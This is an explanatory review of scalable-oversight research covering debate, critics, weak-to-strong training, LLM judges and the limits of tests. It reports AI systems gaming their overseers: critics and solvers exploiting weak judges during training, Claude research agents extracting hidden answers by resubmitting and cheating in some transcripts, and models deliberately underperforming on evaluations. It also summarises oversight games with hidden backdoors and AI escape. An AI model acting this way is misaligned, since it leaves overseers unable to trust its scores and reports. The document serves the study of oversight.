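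These experiments are weak evidence about supervising superhuman systems, because the judges mainly lacked a document, while people supervising a superhuman system might have all the evidence and still not understand it. A debater can help a judge who lacks a document by quoting the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the passage too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says that most of the positive findings come from experiments that withhold material from the judge.

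### AI judges with a real gap in ability

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested weaker AI judges on several kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than on those where the story was hidden from the judge. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

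Elasky and colleagues' own experiment helps explain when debate works. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree. Both then argued their case to a weaker model, which judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

The last column of the table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which is the average of two scores out of 100, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones.

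| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

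The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. A critic could also raise macro-F1 just by making the judge approve fewer answers, without the judge getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves 90% of them at random scores about 40, while one that approves half at random scores 50. But in the three successful pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones, so their judgment did improve.

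Whether a pair benefited depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to read. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability didn't predict which pairs would benefit.

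In these five pairs, which are too few to establish a rule, the judge's own ability didn't predict whether debate would help. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. If that holds generally, debate will not help a judge who is too far behind. The experiment also provides little evidence about debaters who lie, since the critic was free to agree with the answer and nobody had to defend one they thought was wrong.

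### One written critique may be enough

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A single critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate and required fewer resources.

This fits earlier research on critiques, which Elasky and colleagues summarise. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. The critics sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. These false reports can do a lot of harm if the judge trusts the critic, but little if the judge checks every claim.

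Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were better critics. Whether critiques remain useful as models improve depends partly on which of these effects is stronger.

### People judging subjects they know little about

The largest recent test of debate with human judges had more encouraging results than the same study's tests with AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and one of the two had to defend a false statement. The judges were not experts, so they knew less than the debaters without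 the experiment having to hide a document from them.

Carro and colleagues asked the judges to choose between the two statements once before the debate and once after it. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
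| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score. The group had only about 90 people, so its final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That score could be no better than guessing, and it isn't clearly higher than the consultancy result.

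Voting did better, probably because some individual mistakes cancelled out. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer added nothing.

The larger AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could do little to help them. The drop was statistically significant for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, but not quite for Claude Sonnet 4.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates, after instructing some to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. When all three judges were copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. This seems to contradict the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the pattern reversed when the judges were different models. The judges may also have kept false beliefs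 because they were following instructions.

### Training a model through debate

A judge that does well in a single debate may still fail during training, when a model has many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Debate training gives the weak judge help before it decides, unlike weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels.

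The same model played both the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, not to set rewards.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
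| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, it kept the solver's accuracy near its peak later in training. With the judge alone, the solver became better at winning approval while its accuracy fell. Developers without an answer key could not see when this decline began, so they would not know when to stop training.

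When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, letting the solver rebut the critic also helped. With rebuttals, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a single critique. Rebuttals helped more here than in Elasky and colleagues' work, perhaps because the weakened judge had more room to improve.

The success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose a similar restriction.

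They also describe a less successful experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems in 2026. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge, and did so more as training continued. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since both the model and the judge could already handle most of them. If so, results may depend heavily on choosing tasks of the right difficulty, which is hard to do when nobody can check the answers.

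Both experiments had a real but small gap in ability. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could solve 67% of the problems by itself. Mathematics also has definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one in subjects without definite answers.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far behind an overseer can be. They had language models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the right side. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a harmful change hidden in a program. In Wargames, a role-played story, the overseer tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

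Each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They used the resulting curves to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, a gap at which the stronger side's expected score is normally 91%.

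| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate is barely better than chance. It looks far safer than the other three games because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. More links make each gap smaller, but every link has to succeed. If each of three links has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of links that gives the best overall chance in each game, and even then that chance generally fell as the total gap grew.

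How the results change with ability may be more useful than the percentages themselves. In the main Debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped opponents more than overseers. If these patterns continue, developers should prefer kinds of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

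These numbers come from role-playing by early-2025 models and from fitted curves rather than real chains of overseers. They also depend on measuring general ability as a single number. KataGo's losses to a much weaker player show that an overseer with a high rating could still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit every time.

Engels and colleagues point out that even a small risk of oversight failing adds up over successive generations of AI. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing in each generation, and one failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control would drop below half by the seventh.

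## Training and grading strong models with weaker labels

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts before a model learns from them. Another approach accepts the judge's mistakes and relies on the stronger model not to copy them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on answers from much smaller ones. The small model stood in for people, and the large one for a future system with more knowledge than people have.

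### How a student can beat its teacher

Each experiment involves three training runs:

1. A small model, the teacher, trains on correct answers to a task. It then labels new examples, meaning that it gives its own answer to each, and gets some wrong.
2. A large model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its score, the ceiling, shows how well the student could have done.

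The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the result is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number. The measure is unreliable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score would change the result by 0.5.

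A student model can learn to be right from labels that are often wrong. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but always misses sarcasm. The student could learn to tell whether a review is favourable, or to predict whether the teacher would call it favourable, and these two rules differ only on sarcastic reviews. A large model has probably already learned what a favourable review is from its training text, so the labels only need to show that this is the concept to apply. If it learns to predict the teacher instead, it copies the teacher's mistakes and does no better than the teacher.

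### Where the gap closed and where it didn't

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation varied by a factor of ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
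| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences |

The confidence method lets the student keep a high-confidence answer when the label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for small students it did slightly worse than plain training. The chain of models barely helped on language questions and didn't help with preferences, so none of the methods worked in every setting.

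The weak result on preferences matters most for supervision, because developers use models that predict human preferences to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their models predicted preferences but did not use them to train a chatbot, which would have been a harder test.

When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language questions and 5 more on preferences. But finding that point requires correct answers, and developers face the same difficulty when they train a model against a weak judge.

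More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, even though their training rewarded them for matching the teacher's labels.

### Why future students may be different

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic about superhuman systems, partly because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, having learned from so much human writing. Such models may easily learn to say what a person would say and repeat human errors. The large models in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small models.

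The second reason is that people had already written about many of the test tasks, so the student had probably seen good answers during its earlier training. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to read, so a system may hold superhuman knowledge in a form that labels can't easily bring out.

A small experiment with images partly addresses the second reason. The teacher was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and the student had learned from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. But people are good at naming the objects in photographs, so this test stayed within human ability.

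The measure also depends on correct answers, which determine the ceiling and both of the other scores. Nobody would have these answers for a task that people can't evaluate. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student model outperforms its weaker teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Evaluators can measure disagreement without an answer key, so this result could help above the human level. They would still have to know that the assumptions hold, since a student can also disagree with its teacher because the student is wrong. The paper also finds that the teacher's quality is one of the main limits on the student's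 performance, and it warns against training the student for too long.

### Claude agents search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic gave this research problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents worked on predicting chat preferences, the kind of task on which plain training had recovered the least of the gap. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

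Each agent had its own workspace and a different starting suggestion, and all shared their findings on a forum. Before any training, one of their methods prompts the student for its own answers in several ways. It uses those answers to estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, corrects the labels, and trains the student on them. This method recovered 0.78.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score. Some extracted answers by changing their prediction on one example, resubmitting, and keeping whichever version scored higher. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

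Even an honest agent benefited indirectly from the correct answers, because it kept the methods that scored well against them. With a superhuman student there would be no such score, so people would have to choose a method on tasks with known answers and then trust it on tasks without them. How well the methods transfer to those tasks therefore matters more than the 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for two of the best methods when applied to new tasks. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the best human result on code. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's initial judgments, which were poor there.

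Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their method of eliciting those preferences was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

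In a follow-up, Anthropic had a weaker model design the training of a stronger one instead of labelling its examples. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its training in good behaviour. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on tests for problems such as deception and flattery. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method, which used just over 2,000 training examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

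This is a much more realistic test than one with two small models. In the wider study of ten kinds of bad behaviour, the best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents again had scores to guide them, and some bad behaviour is too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for it. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts.

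### Using a weaker model's answers as the key

Evaluators can also use weak labels to grade a model, but the results can be badly wrong even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions but no answer key, so evaluators use a judge model's answers instead. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and model B on those 80 and 10 more. Each model loses a point wherever it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is more accurate.

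| Model | Truly right | Matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 |
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 90 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 |

Model A matches the judge on the 80 questions that both get right and on the 15 that both get wrong. A model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong, so the ranking is reversed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this happens on yes-or-no questions whenever the models correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but the effect is still visible. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the exam benchmark MMLU, and using its answers as the key changed the ranking of ten leading models a great deal.

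A high rate of agreement with experts, which evaluators often cite to defend a judge, does not guarantee that the judge will rank models correctly. A judge that grades 90% of a model's answers correctly may still put the model's score 10 points too high or too low. Because it could overrate one model and underrate another, only a true difference of more than 20 points would guarantee the right order, and leading models usually differ by a few points.

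### Saving at most half the expert labels

The usual remedy is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of 100,000 answers. Experts grade a random 1,000 of them and accept 5 percentage points fewer than the judge did on the same 1,000, so the corrected score is 80%.

This correction is right on average, however biased the judge is. The remaining error comes mainly from chance in which 1,000 answers were selected for the experts to mark. A good judge reduces that error, so evaluators need fewer expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can save more than half the expert labels, however many answers the judge marks.

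For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers. It then rejects 200 answers, half of them wrongly.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which for a yes-or-no quantity is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a "yes".

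- Without the judge, 90% of answers are right, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- With the judge, the 80% of answers that it accepts are all right and contribute nothing. The 20% that it rejects are right half the time, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Since 0.05 / 0.09 is about 0.56, 556 expert labels with the judge's help are as good as 1,000 without it.

The same reasoning applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the model. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does, so at least half of its rejections are wrong, and only an expert can find out which ones.

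The best possible saving in expert labels depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true ones. The share of expert labels still needed is then 1 − ρ². Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 under their assumptions, and in the example ρ² is 0.44. If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate, 505 expert labels would be needed at best, instead of 1,000.

Most judges would save fewer labels than this. If the judge in the example had the same error rate on right and wrong answers, evaluators would need 610 labels. A judge that accepted every answer would save no labels, even though it would also mark 90% of the answers correctly.

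Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on real data from MMLU and MT-Bench, a test on which experts compare chatbots' answers. The saving was below half in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the saving, but it was still below half when the model being judged was about as good as the judge or better.

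### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that experts mark a random sample of answers. They could mark more of the answers where the judge seems unreliable, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests, dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely exceeded the factor of two. The theorem also assumes that every answer is marked either right or wrong, and it ignores the content of the questions. A method that could predict from a question how likely the judge is to be wrong might do better.

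The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit on label savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of 20, so 50 labels might replace 1,000. That is a reason to look for tasks where checking is easy and for ways to help judges, such as debate. A method that makes the judge more accurate than the model removes the factor-of-two limit.

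Another tempting saving is to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this works only if the error rates stay the same from model to model. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 76% of its answers accepted, and evaluators can work back from that to the true score:

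(0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80

Now suppose a new model is also right 80% of the time, but the judge accepts 40% of its mistakes because they are more convincing. The judge then accepts 80% of the model's answers, and the same formula gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. Better models may well make more convincing mistakes, so the error could favour the models that evaluators most need to measure.

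The theorem also applies when people do the grading. If a model is more accurate than the experts who mark it, their marks are weak labels, not ground truth. Evaluators would need a better source of correct answers to measure the experts' bias, and above the human level such a source may not exist. Without one, halving the number of correct labels needed is little help.

### What a pass shows

All this concerns how accurately an examiner can estimate a score. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) instead examines what we can infer about ability from a score, by considering which inputs the examiner and the examinee can each tell apart. An agent that can't tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way. Its inputs therefore fall into groups, and the agent is "sharper" if it divides them more finely.

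The theory has two main theorems. The first is that an examinee that makes every distinction its examiner makes can pass any test the examiner can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable answer. It can also behave exactly like an examinee that makes no distinctions beyond the examiner's. The second is that an examinee will fail if the examiner asks two questions that have no acceptable answer in common and the examinee can't tell them apart.

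Together, they mean that a pass puts a lower bound on how fine a distinction the examinee can see, but no upper bound. The examinee must see any distinction it acts on, but it may also see finer ones that it ignores.

Mahran gives an example with 20 worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The examiner reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the examiner sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

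| What the examinee sees | Result |
|---|---|
| The answer and the reasoning | Can pass on all 20 |
| Only the answer | Can pass on all 20 |
| Only the answer, and mistakes an 8 for a 3 | Fails at least once |
| The answer and the reasoning, but mistakes an 8 for a 3 | Fails at least once |

The examiner can't tell the first examinee from the second, although only the first can recognise flawed reasoning. Longer tests don't help, because the examiner still reads only the answers. The last examinee fails even though it sees something the examiner misses, so failing doesn't mean being worse overall.

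A second examiner who reads the reasoning would raise the floor. The first examinee could show that it recognises flaws, while the second would fail on some solutions. An extra examiner helps only if they see a difference the others miss, so ten copies of an examiner who reads only the answers are no better than one.

Models can also score below their ability on purpose. In the example, the first examinee could keep ignoring the reasoning, and neither examiner could tell the two examinees apart. So a failure doesn't set an upper limit on ability either, unless the examiner has reason to believe that the examinee is trying. Mahran concludes that developers who use test results alone to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability are assuming that the model cooperated.

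### How far the theory reaches

Others had already argued that tests give only lower bounds on an ability, usually on the grounds that testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Mahran adds that trying harder with the examinee can't reveal anything the examiner can't see.

Part of the theory is true almost by definition, because nobody can tell two models apart by reading their replies if those replies are always identical. In practice, a strong model may not be able to imitate a weaker one that closely. Mahran proves that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that a model could work out what they are. The strong model would also have to know how the weaker one behaves, including which mistakes it makes.

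A more serious difficulty is that a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other. It would therefore pass every echo test and count as perfectly sharp, even if it understands nothing. Mahran acknowledges this and says that such a model's wrong answers are failures of competence, which the theory doesn't measure. The floor that the theory guarantees is therefore very low for current language models, and we can learn much more about what they can do by testing them on problems.

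The guarantee that a weak examinee will fail also requires the examiner to ask about every input, which is rarely possible. Suppose an examinee confuses one pair among 10,000 inputs, and the examiner tests 1,000 inputs at random. The chance that the sample includes both inputs in that pair is only about 1%.

Random replies are less of a problem. An examinee that guesses on a pair of inputs it can't tell apart passes on both at most a quarter of the time. If the examiner asks about each input ten times, the chance of passing every time falls to about one in a million. The theory doesn't yet cover examinees that remember earlier questions or that can tell two inputs apart only some of the time.

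A test is limited by what its examiners can recognise, which may be far beyond what they can do. For example, someone can check a completed sudoku that they couldn't have solved.

### Which limits remain with an outside checker

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a correct proof that no person could follow. Programs that run code, the rules of a game and laboratory measurements can similarly be used to check answers in other fields. Such checkers remove some, but not all, of the limits on training and grading.

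Automatic checks can make the weak teacher unnecessary in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), reports that developers have greatly improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming by comparing answers with known solutions or by running the code. Some of the Claude agents did much the same. They were supposed to use a weak teacher's labels to train a student to judge code, but they wrote tests and ran the code instead. That was cheating in the experiment because it avoided the problem the researchers wanted to study, but a developer who only wanted correct labels should do the same.

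The half-the-labels limit also doesn't apply here, because it holds only when the judge is no more accurate than the model, and a sound checker makes almost no mistakes about the statement it checks. The checker can also mark every answer, so evaluators don't need to estimate a score from a sample.

A proof checker still can't establish the upper limit of a system's ability. If a system fails to prove a theorem, the checker can't determine whether the proof was beyond the system, whether the system needed more time, or whether it deliberately underperformed.

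Most checkers also cover only part of a job, just as a test suite covers only part of what a program does. Evaluators still have to rely on a weak judge for the rest. A model trained on the whole job may learn to satisfy the checker and neglect everything else.

When no checker exists, developers increasingly use substitutes, such as another model's verdict or agreement among several of the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues warn that these signals become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. In the most automated systems, one model sets the tasks, another solves them and a third marks the results. The three can adapt to one another, so their scores may keep rising even when an outside test would show no improvement.

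Mahran's theory suggests that evidence is independent when the model can't influence it. An examiner who compares several sources can catch a false report if at least one such source would show the difference. Suppose an agent reports that it backed up a database before deleting it. Asking the agent for a fuller explanation adds little, because the agent writes that too. The storage system's log can show whether the backup happened, provided the agent can't edit it, and whoever reads the log doesn't need to understand the rest of the agent's work.
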